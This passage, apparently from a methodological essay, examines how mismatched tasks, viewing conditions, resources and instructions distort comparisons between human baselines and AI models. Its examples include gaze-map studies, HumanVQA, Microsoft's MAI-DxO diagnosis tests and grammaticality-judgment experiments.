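The people in the free-view dataset did have a task. Chen and colleagues, who collected the data, report that ten students looked at each image "in anticipation of a memory test". Zhang noticed this and told the models they were viewing the image to remember it for a later memory test, so the people and the models had matching tasks even though the comparison is labelled free-view.

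Other descriptions of the same data omit the memory test. The dataset's web page, *COCO-FreeView*, says that viewers had no target to find and didn't have to respond, but not that they expected a test. *Unified Attention Modeling for Efficient Free-Viewing and Visual Search via Shared Representations* (2025) describes the participants as exploring the images "without any specific task". Someone relying on either description would probably prompt a model to look around freely, without knowing that the people were memorizing the images.

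Nobody seems to have measured how much this would lower the similarity score on these images. Zhao and colleagues expected the two instructions to differ most for inconspicuous objects, which memorizers might feel they need to look at but free viewers have little reason to. The drop is likely to be much smaller than the one between free viewing and search, but anyone who had only the dataset and its label could not detect it.

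### How real people score against the wrong baseline

Even a perfect imitation of a person would score lower if it were compared with people doing a different task. For images without the search object, Chen and colleagues used the map from people who were searching to predict the map from people who were memorizing, and the reverse. The correlation was 0.281, compared with 0.433 and 0.456 for people doing the same task.

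So a model that behaved exactly like a human searcher would get about 62% of the free-view ceiling, and an evaluator might report that it still needed much improvement. Even 62% may be too high, because the same-task figures compare two groups of five people, while the cross-task figure can draw on all ten people in each dataset, and larger groups give less noisy maps.

The percentage also depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues calculated normalized scanpath saliency too, which is how far above average a map is at the points where people fixated. By that measure, people doing the wrong task reached only 50% to 54% of the ceiling.

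A model's score also drops when it is tested on a different task from the one it was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on different human data. The model trained on free viewing scored 0.588 for free viewing and 0.336 for searches where the object was absent. The model trained on those searches scored 0.359 for free viewing and 0.540 for the searches. DeepGaze II, an older model that other researchers had trained on human fixations, scored 0.46 for free viewing but only 0.24 for searches where the object was present. It reaches the human ceiling for free viewing, but its search score alone would make it look like a poor model of human attention.

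Some of this loss may come from viewing time, which is a test condition and not part of the framing. The memorizers looked at every image for five seconds and averaged 14.5 fixations. The searchers could stop as soon as they had an answer, and they averaged 2.6 fixations when the object was there and 5.0 when it wasn't. But fixations differed by task from the start. Using only the first three, a classifier could tell which of the three tasks a person was doing 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

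### High scores from models that barely change

A matched comparison avoids the mismatch loss, but a high matched score doesn't show that a model responds to its task. In an experiment by Christian and colleagues, for example, 49 students viewed 200 photographs containing people. In the Social task, 27 students picked a person in the image and said what that person was paying attention to ("The man is paying attention to the red truck"). In the Describe task, the other 22 described the whole scene.

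The researchers then trained four small captioning models on both tasks. Each model had an encoder, which turns the image into a grid of 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption word by word. The four models combined two encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with two decoders, an LSTM and a transformer. The LSTM is an older design that carries a memory from word to word, and the transformer is the design behind today's large language models. The researchers used the decoder's attention weights as the model's map.

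| | Social, share of ceiling | Describe, share of ceiling | Similarity between the two tasks' maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 89% | 0.745 |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 83% | 0.767 |
| CNN with transformer | 74% | 60% | 0.344 |
| ViT with transformer | 57% | 47% | 0.349 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0.658 |

The LSTM models were closest to human gaze on both tasks, but their maps changed less between the tasks than people's did. An evaluator who saw only the first two columns would probably assume these models had also learned to shift their attention the way people do.

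A model can score high on both tasks without changing its map much between them, because people's own maps for the two tasks overlap. Suppose the two human maps correlate at ρ, and a model always produces their average, whatever its task. For ordinary correlations, that average correlates √((1 + ρ)/2) with each human map. If ρ is 0.658, the model would score 0.91 on both tasks. Even if ρ were 0.281, as it was for searching and memorizing, it would score 0.80.

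Christian and colleagues scored some simple maps that come close to doing this. One just marked every person in the photograph. It got 98% of the ceiling on the Social task, more than any of the four trained models, and 80% on the Describe task. Another averaged where participants had looked in the other 199 images, mostly the center, so it contained no information about the picture being scored. It got 94% of the ceiling on the Describe task, more than any trained model.

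When the researchers statistically removed the effect of this center map, the score of the CNN with an LSTM fell from 89% to 68% of the ceiling on the Social task and to 54% on the Describe task. So the model had learned something about each image, but a good part of its original score came from people's tendency to look at the middle of pictures.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

It isn't clear that the LSTM models were less sensitive to the task than people. The human figure of 0.658 comes from two separate groups of students, and random differences between the groups lower it. The models' maps have no such noise. With more participants, the human figure would probably rise toward the LSTM models' 0.75 to 0.77. The transformer models changed far more with the task than people did, and their figures were further from the human one than the LSTM models' were, so greater sensitivity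 to the task didn't mean a model was more like people here either.

The models also switched tasks through further training, whereas a person looks at the picture differently after hearing a new instruction. For the Social task, Christian and colleagues trained each Describe model further on 3,299 captions from another 17 people, then compared the saved versions (checkpoints) from before and after. The similarity between a model's two maps therefore depends on how much the extra training changed the model. It can't show whether a single model would respond to an instruction, which Zhang's experiment tests.

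Another problem is that the LSTM models' attention was almost completely flat, spread over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people's gaze was concentrated on roughly 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. A flat map can still get a high score because the researchers used a rank correlation, which counts a tiny difference between two patches the same as a large one. They suggest that spread-out maps may also benefit from covering the places people glance at while working out what is in the picture. But the LSTM models also scored higher than the transformer models on the other measures, including ones that aren't based on ranks.

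The same paper may have a baseline mismatch of its own. The researchers used the models' attention maps to predict brain activity in eight people whose scans are in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They expected the best predictions in the parietal cortex, a region associated with directing attention, but the predictions there were the worst of the four regions they tested. One possible explanation they offer is that the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the center of each image and said whether they had seen it before, while the models were captioning. This is plausible but untested, and testing it would require new scans of people writing or speaking captions.

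### Checking what each side was told

Researchers don't always describe the model's task accurately either. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) recorded the gaze of ten students looking at 33 scenes, some with hazards such as traffic or obstacles. They compared the students' gaze maps with maps from GPT-4o and found an average correlation of 0.515. They conclude that GPT-4o can identify regions of potential risk that broadly correspond to where people naturally look.

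The researchers told the students that they would later choose the images they liked most and least, to avoid directing their attention to danger. The paper describes GPT-4o as "prompted to identify potential risks", which would make this a clear baseline mismatch. But the prompt in the appendix instructs the model to predict where many observers would look during ten seconds of free viewing. It lists hazards only as one of several things to prioritize, along with faces, people, vehicles, animals and text.

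The comparison was therefore better matched than the paper suggests. People looked at pictures they would later choose between, and the model predicted where people look in general. But the result can't support the conclusion about risk, because neither the people nor the model were asked to find risks. GPT-4o might have scored 0.515 by marking faces and vehicles near the center of the image, especially as the prompt told it to favor the center slightly. It is hard to say whether 0.515 is high or low because Wang and Vallejo didn't calculate a human ceiling, although they could have done so from the separate maps they had for each student.

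HVSBench, a benchmark of about 85,000 questions on whether models see images as people do, separates its tasks more carefully. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models See Like Humans?* (Lin, Ye and Lau, 2024) uses the same two human datasets as Zhang, but with separate questions for free viewing and for searching. Each prompt names the task. For example, one asks the model to predict where someone searching for a sink would look. But the free-viewing prompts don't mention the memory test, and the paper calls free viewing "task-free".

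The design also can't show whether a model can distinguish between the tasks. Some questions give two sequences of fixations and ask which one fits the image. The wrong answer comes from someone looking at a different image, so a model can answer correctly by checking which sequence lands on objects, without having to tell a searcher from a free viewer of the same image.

Other tasks require the model to produce a sequence of fixations itself, and for these the lowest plausible score matters as much as the ceiling. For free viewing, people's sequences scored 0.886 against each other for position. A human sequence taken from a different image scored 0.830, which is 94% of that. GPT-4o scored 0.804, lower than the human sequence from the different image.

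## How test conditions move the human accuracy score

Human accuracy is easier to work with than a similarity score because researchers can measure how much a change of task affects accuracy without testing any model. A similarity score depends on both a model and people, so researchers have to work out the effect of a mismatch again for each model.

### Splitting the gap

Let M be a model's accuracy and H(t) the accuracy of people doing task t. Suppose task a matches what the model did, but the people behind the baseline did task b. The reported gap is M − H(b), and adding and subtracting H(a) gives

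M − H(b) = [M − H(a)] + [H(a) − H(b)]

The first bracket is the gap on the matched task, which is what the evaluator wanted to know. The second is the shift in the human score between the two tasks.

The shift doesn't depend on M, so it is the same for every model. A mismatched baseline raises or lowers the human score but doesn't change the order of the models. A leaderboard can therefore rank models reliably even when its comparison with people is unreliable. The result of that comparison reverses only for models that score between H(a) and H(b).

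The same arithmetic works for any score averaged over test items, such as the share of scenarios in which someone tells the truth.

### Four ways to look at the same picture

Kang and colleagues designed HumanVQA to measure this shift. 100 people did the experiment online, 20 did the same experiment in a laboratory, and 33 joined a later study of the answer format. Together, these 153 people completed 35,136 trials. The questions came from ten existing benchmarks, 96 from each. In the main study every question had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

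Each online participant answered 60 questions in each of the experiment's four conditions. The researchers rotated the questions between conditions, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the differences in accuracy.

| Condition | Image visible for | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Models scoring higher, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 13 |
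| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | As long as people liked | After the image | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | As long as people liked | Before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

Kang and colleagues report the counts for the first and last rows, and the other two can be calculated from the accuracy they list for each model. The seventh model in the free-viewing row, InternVL2.5-1B, scores only a tenth of a point higher than people.

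Reading the question first added 5.2 points when people had unlimited time but only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds, probably because knowing where to look doesn't help much if the picture disappears before the eyes can move. "Free viewing" here also involves a memory task, since participants know that a question is coming and that the image will be gone when they answer.

The shift varies a lot between benchmarks. People scored higher with guided search than after a glimpse on all ten, by 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model can tell which of two similar captions fits an image, and by 24.4 points on xAI's RealWorldQA. The shift can be even larger on a single question. All five people who saw one question under guided search got it right, compared with one of six after a glimpse. At least one other question was easier after a glimpse. An evaluator therefore can't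 use the shift measured on one benchmark to correct the human score on another.

### The split for a model at 75%

LLaMA3.2-11B, a model from Meta, scored 74.9%, or about 75%. Guided search is the closest match to its task, because it receives the question and the image together. If an evaluator has only the glimpse baseline, the split is

75 − 66.9 = (75 − 81.0) + (81.0 − 66.9)

or 8.1 = −6.0 + 14.1. The model is 6 points behind people on the matched task, and the shift turns that into an 8-point lead. (Kang and colleagues give the shift as 14.0, from unrounded scores, with a 95% interval of 12.5 to 15.6.)

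For seven of the 20 models, the choice of human baseline changes whether the model or people score higher. For the other 13, it changes only the size of the gap. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the most accurate model, scored 93.5%, which is 26.6 points above the glimpse baseline and 12.5 above the guided search baseline. CLIP-B/16, the least accurate, scored below people in every condition.

### When the models' task changes too

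Models keep their ranking only if the test they take stays the same. In the study of answer formats, Kang and colleagues took 192 of the two-option questions and restored the original benchmarks' options, usually four or five. Human accuracy under guided search fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, partly because guessing now gave about 25%. The difference between guided search and a glimpse barely changed, from 14.4 points with two options to 16.7 with the original ones.

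The models' scores fell by very different amounts. Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 81.7% to 51.3%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite dropped only from 73.8% to 72.7% and overtook Qwen2.5-3B. An evaluator who used the two-option human score for models answering the original questions would also misjudge some of them. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% with the original options, 8.5 points above people who had the same options but 7.3 points below people who had two.

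### What benchmark reports leave out

Calculating the shift for a published benchmark first requires knowing what its human participants did. Kang and colleagues looked for this information in the reports behind 101 image-question benchmarks from VLMEvalKit, a widely used testing toolkit. They used GPT-4o to find the relevant passages, and a researcher checked every entry.

Of the 101 reports, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues describe this as a gap in documentation. The original studies may have been well run, but readers can't reconstruct them.

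Three of the ten benchmarks in HumanVQA had published a single human accuracy score, so the researchers could compare it with their own.

| Benchmark | Published human score | HumanVQA, glimpse | HumanVQA, guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 48.0% | 60.6% |

Winoground's published score is close to the guided-search figure, but those for V* and MMVP are far above anything people achieved in HumanVQA. The comparison is rough, because the published scores cover each full benchmark in its original format, while HumanVQA used 96 two-option questions from each. But these differences make the gaps harder to explain, since having only two options should, if anything, have made V* easier. MMVP's published score is also stricter than HumanVQA's, because it counts a pair of questions as correct only if both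 answers are right.

The display is the most likely explanation for the V* score. V* asks about small details in large images, but HumanVQA showed every image between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide, with no way to zoom in, so many of the details may have been too small to see. Accuracy across all the benchmarks rose by only 2.7 points from the smallest size to the largest, which fits this explanation if the details were still too small at 6.7 inches. Repeating the test with zoom would show whether the explanation is right.

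The report that gave its screen resolution was the one for V*. Recording one condition wasn't enough to let others reproduce the score.

### Asking models to answer like people

Collecting human data under several conditions is expensive, and one shortcut is to ask a model how people would have answered. Kang and colleagues tested this with 12 models. Each model saw the image and question as usual, along with a description of how a person had viewed the image, such as for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. The model then predicted which option that person chose.

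To judge the predictions, the researchers compared the questions the model got wrong with those most people got wrong. They counted the questions that only one of the two got right, then divided by the count expected if the model had made the same number of mistakes on random questions. A ratio of 1 means the model and people share no more mistakes than chance would produce, and a lower ratio means they tend to miss the same questions. SigLIP, a model that matches images to captions, disagreed with the glimpse majority on about 370 questions, compared with about 430 expected by chance, for a ratio of 0.87.

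The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers, but on average the new answers were slightly further from those of people in the stated condition. Most text-generating models made mistakes most like those of free viewers, whichever condition the prompt described. The accuracy of a model's predictions varied by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 for people.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. A perfect forecaster would name the most popular answer each time. Because the majority tends to be right more often than one person, the forecaster's accuracy would vary less than people's. The comparison of mistakes avoids this problem because it uses the majority's answers as the target.

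The test was also a poor one for four of the 12 models, which only score how well a piece of text fits an image and so can't follow an instruction in the usual sense. The 12 didn't include the study's two most accurate models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, which might do better. For now, evaluators who need to know how a condition affects people have to test it on them.

### Why guided search is the suggested standard

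Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard reference for VLMs, mainly because it best matches how researchers test the models, which normally get the question along with the image and have no equivalent of an 80-millisecond limit. People also agree most under guided search. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between a participant's results and the majority of the others was 0.63 under guided search and 0.37 after a glimpse.

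The first reason matters more, because people can agree with each other while doing the wrong task. Human accuracy after a glimpse would be a better baseline for a claim about what drivers take in from a road sign as they pass it.

People could score higher than they did under guided search. Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most guided-search participants got wrong. For the eleven strongest text-generating models, 76% of those questions came from three benchmarks, V*, RealWorldQA and MME-RealWorld, that together supplied only 30% of the test. Kang and colleagues advise evaluators to let people zoom in on such images or to label the human score as limited by the display.

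The label could change the main result. V* makes up a tenth of the questions. If people had scored the published 98.95% on it instead of 60.6%, their overall guided-search accuracy would have been about 84.8%, and four models would have beaten them instead of six.

### Doctors without their usual resources

Professionals normally look things up and ask colleagues, so a test that prevents this can lower their scores too. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system reads a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies only the information requested.

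Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to simulate five doctors debating what to do next. Its most accurate version diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9%.

The doctors worked without their usual resources. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), adds that they had no access to colleagues or textbooks, and says this was "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance". The ban on searching also had a practical reason, because the journal had published the cases online and a doctor with a search engine might have found the answer instead of working it out.

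The comparison had some smaller mismatches. The 85.5% covers all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. The doctors also made one request at a time, whereas MAI-DxO could make several at once. Nori and colleagues ran a standard version of MAI-DxO both ways on the doctors' 56 cases, and it scored 83.9% each time, so neither difference can account for the lead. The researchers also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

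Three clinicians objected in a BMJ blog reply, *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025), that the study denied doctors core resources of modern practice, that 21 doctors were too few, and that the cases were unusually hard. The objection about sample size is the weakest, because even the best doctor scored only 41%. The comparison is reasonably well matched for a claim about diagnosing from memory, because MAI-DxO could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, so it couldn't look anything up either. But the objection about resources holds if the study is meant to show how well doctors diagnose at work.

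### Giving the doctors their books back

A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, included doctors who could look things up. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that generalists scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and web search. MAI-DxO scored 83%. The split is

83 − 22 = (83 − 36) + (36 − 22)

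or 61 = 47 + 14. If the two groups of doctors were comparable, a little under a quarter of the lead came from taking away their references. The system is still well ahead without it.

The change looks bigger as a ratio. MAI-DxO was about 3.7 times as accurate as doctors without references, and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them. The Korean article leads with the 3.7 figure, while Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) uses the phrase "more than twice as accurate".

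Giving doctors access to textbooks doesn't settle which doctors should be tested. 박 also reports an objection from TechCrunch, a technology news site, that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues had raised the same issue in 2025, when they asked whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. A specialist team would be a different population, and its score could be much higher than 36%.

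Google researchers had already measured how much looking things up helps doctors on similar cases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 doctors read 302 cases from the same journal. Two doctors were assigned to each case, and both first listed possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and standard medical references, while the other could also use AMIE, Google's diagnostic model.

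After doctors searched, the correct diagnosis entered their first ten suggestions in 37 cases and dropped out in 12, a net gain of 25 out of 302 cases, or about 8 points. The overall scores, 33.6% without help and 44.5% after searching, differ by 11 points because the first includes the doctors who went on to use AMIE, who had started out with lower scores. The modest gain suggests that most doctors with a search engine weren't simply finding the published answer, which was Microsoft's worry. AMIE alone scored 59.1%, higher than the doctors who could search.

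Another way to match the conditions is to give both sides the same patient records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced doctors at diagnosing emergency patients, using only the health records and limited information available at the time. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, reports that the model scored 67.1% and doctors 55.3% on 76 patients at triage, a difference of nine patients. This gap is much smaller than Microsoft's, but matching the conditions may not be the reason, because the cases and the model were also different. Both sides also had only text, whereas an emergency doctor can normally see the patient.

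When a study reports several human scores, later writers have to choose one. The same supplement lists the human score in McDuff and colleagues' study as 44.4%, for doctors who could search and got credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in their top ten. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, compares OpenAI's o3 model, which put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, with 20 doctors who scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. That 15.9% matches McDuff and colleagues' figure for how often unaided doctors put the correct diagnosis first, which rose to 24.3% after they searched.

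## Instructions and practice given to one side only

Microsoft's first test denied doctors resources they normally have, which made the human score too low. A comparison can also put the model at a disadvantage. People in an experiment usually get instructions and often some practice, while the model may see only the test items. If the model then scores lower, it may lack preparation rather than ability.

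### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses a distinction from linguistics to explain the problem. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor motor control, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them a puppet show in which some objects floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

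Firestone argues that a difference in performance is good evidence of a difference in competence only if both sides worked under comparable constraints. He suggests three ways to achieve this:

- Limit the machine like a person. One team altered photos of cats until models that saw them through a simulated retina called them dogs. The altered cats also looked doglike to people.
- Limit the person like a machine, for example by making people choose from a fixed list of labels.
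- Give each side a version of the task that suits it. Psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because a rat has no use for dollars.

Fairer conditions don't always make a difference disappear. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

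Firestone's example for machines is a 2018 study of nine image-recognition networks, which had to classify two simple shapes as the same or different. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the shapes gave people no obvious advantage. Firestone therefore thinks the difference was real, at least for networks of that type.

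### Auxiliary task demands

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding an unusual question format. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, point out that removing such demands makes a test a purer measure of that ability, which isn't the same as making it easier. For example, bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a reading task without changing the arithmetic.

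One of the study's test questions says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the tempting answer. The researchers scored models both on the answers they wrote and on whether they gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Models generally scored higher with the second method, which is less demanding, on this and three other kinds of task. The gap was largest for smaller or less trained models, so a demanding format can make a weak model look even weaker.

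Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, suggest that an auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability in question. Disputes are often about the second condition.

### Nested grammar

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences like this. They checked whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

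The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the sentence left out "near the cabinet". When the phrase was included, they preferred the wrong form more than half the time in one of the eight combinations of singular and plural, the one with a singular noun between two plural ones.

The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian by Lakretz and others, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). 61 students in Milan read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed an error. The experimenters explained what kinds of errors to expect and gave the students 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions. After every sentence, they told the student whether the answer was correct. Each student read 540 sentences in the main experiment. The GPT-2 models had no instructions or examples.

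Some of the differences favored the models. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and couldn't look back, while a language model can use everything earlier in the sentence. The students also had to watch for several kinds of errors, while the models only had to choose between two verb forms.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a later study in which Andrew Lampinen gave models some preparation too. He showed two sizes of the language model Chinchilla either two or eight example sentences before testing them. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every type of sentence. With eight, both models improved significantly. The two-example prompt still contained less information than the instructions people had received.

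The prompt may not explain the whole difference, because Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2. But the same models improved when given eight examples instead of two, so the prompt clearly mattered.

The original result still describes what GPT-2 does without a prompt, but it no longer supports the claim that people handle these sentences better than models of this type. If anything, the models do better. Lappin attributes this to memory, since people find it harder to keep track of a sentence as the nesting gets deeper, while a model still has access to all the words.

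*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't fit current language models. People struggle with nested sentences partly because their time and memory are limited, but according to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change what a model does.

Millière and Rathkopf give examples from other tasks where more processing does help. Models that fail to answer a problem directly can often solve it by writing out intermediate steps. They also describe an experimental model that can spend more or fewer internal steps on a question. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". With a few steps it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks". These examples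 don't involve nested grammar, but they make it hard to claim that the distinction never applies to models.

Newer models still differ from people on other kinds of difficult sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader at first, are harder for models than the other structures in the study. Of two types of garden-path sentence, the one that was harder for people was easier for models.

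### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was "grammatically correct in English". They asked about each sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and answered yes 75% of the time. One model, davinci3, answered yes 89% of the time, so it got nearly all the grammatical sentences right and most of the ungrammatical ones wrong. The 80 people who judged the same sentences did much better.

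People and models got the same question, but people were also told to press C for correct and N for incorrect. The models could answer in any form, and the researchers then decided what each answer meant. People may also have benefited from practice. Each person saw only one type of sentence, with ten examples repeated ten times, while the models got all eight types mixed together. The researchers also excluded 14 people who failed a simple attention check, and the models had no equivalent.

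*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with the exact prompt people had seen. Davinci3's bias toward yes disappeared, but its accuracy stayed near chance, so the answer format seems to explain the bias but not the low score. An older model, davinci2, still had both problems, while the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people.

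They also tested the two davinci models without asking a question. A language model gives every string of words a probability, so they paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical point. A pair might be "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability almost every time, except when the sentences were deeply nested. People also did badly on those, getting 47.1% correct.

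In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this method held people and models to different standards, because people judged one sentence at a time while the models only had to rank two. Leivada and colleagues looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off sorted 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, which was about as accurate as asking the models directly. The same group later added that the sentences were already online when Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which may have helped those models.

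The objection to using pairs is fair, but a single cut-off isn't a good test either. A long sentence full of rare words is improbable even if its grammar is perfect. Researchers who use probabilities to predict people's ratings often correct for this, for example with a score that Lappin describes:

SLOR = [log P(S) − log P_u(S)] / |S|

P(S) is the probability the model gives to sentence S, P_u(S) is the probability based only on how common each word is, and |S| is the sentence's length. Leivada and colleagues did not correct their probabilities for word frequency or sentence length, so their cut-off could have failed even if the models knew the grammar.

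More recent models can rate single sentences much as people do. Lappin describes a 2026 experiment by Jang and others that used sentences from material published after the models' training, so the models couldn't have memorized them. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, and those of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, at 0.88. When the researchers used InternVL3-8B's sentence probabilities instead of asking it for ratings, the correlation was only 0.72. Asking this model explicitly therefore didn't put it at a disadvantage, which fits Hu and Frank's finding that task demands matter less for more capable models.

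### Ordinary readers or linguists?

An evaluator also has to decide whose judgment of grammar a model should match. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) had 120 people rate seven sentences that a later paper by Dentella and others had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Goldberg's team then had GPT-4o rate new sentences of the same kinds, first with the instructions people got and then with a request to answer as professional linguists would. The table shows four of the seven, rated from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical).

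| Sentence people rated | Label | People | GPT-4o, same instructions | GPT-4o, as a linguist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs dogs dog dogs. | Grammatical | 2.08 | 2 | 7 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | Ungrammatical | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | Ungrammatical | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | Grammatical | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |

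People disagree with the label in all four rows. The last sentence is grammatical because the clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack, but few readers work that out. Given the same instructions as people, GPT-4o gives the same answer as they do in three of the four rows. When it answers as a linguist, it matches the label in three of these four rows and in five of the seven overall.

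Ordinary readers' ratings are the right reference for a writing assistant that should avoid sentences people find hard to read, while the labels are better for a tool that checks whether a sentence follows the rules. A model given only the question has to guess which reference the evaluator wants.

### Naming nonsense images

Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but image-recognition models confidently label them as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo. Researchers took this as a sign that machines see very differently from people.

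Firestone points out that the models could not label an image as meaningless. AlexNet, an influential early network, had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could describe the image however they liked. In a 2019 experiment, Firestone and Zhou restricted people in a similar way. They showed people each image with the model's label and one or more random labels, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People chose the model's label more often than chance would predict.

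People could beat chance without seeing a crossword puzzle, because they only had to find the pattern slightly more like a crossword than like a bagel. Firestone accepts this and thinks AlexNet was doing much the same thing, picking the best label available. In 2020, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed how much agreement such experiments show. Replacing the random labels with others that also suit the pattern would make the test stricter, since "starfish" is easy to rule out for an image of black and white bars.

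The size of the agreement is therefore still in question, but the original argument has a problem either way, because a strange answer is weak evidence of strange perception if the model had no sensible answer to choose. An alignment evaluation can have the same problem if it makes a model choose between two bad actions while the people it is compared with can say "neither".

### Shape or texture

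People call a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin a cat, but most image-recognition networks of the late 2010s classified it as an elephant. Some researchers saw this as a crucial difference between human and machine vision.

In this case, the networks' practice was the problem, because their training images had never required them to use shape. Firestone reports that Geirhos and others (2019) repainted a set of training images in the style of other pictures, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. Networks trained on these images classified the elephant-skinned cat as a cat. Another team made networks favor shape over texture just by adding blur, color distortion and similar noise to the training images.

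Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape but didn't need to until their training required it. That is true of this type of network, but retraining alters the individual network, so the experiment can't show that the original networks already had the ability. Lampinen's result is better evidence of a hidden ability because a prompt leaves the model unchanged.

Researchers can now try the same approach on shape and texture with vision-language models. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt shifts such a model's preference between the two. This suggests that the preference depends partly on how the model interprets the question. "What is this?" could refer to the animal or its skin, and most people assume it refers to the animal.

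An evaluator could check this by asking both people and models about the object and then about its surface. If both can answer both questions, they differ only in which one they answer by default. If the model says "elephant" even when asked which animal has that outline, it probably has trouble with shape.

### When the same words set a different task

Giving a model the same instructions people received, word for word, is a good starting point, but people also bring knowledge that the instructions leave out. Participants in an online study usually realize that the odd sentences are deliberate and that the researcher wants one of the listed answers, while a model may need to be told both.

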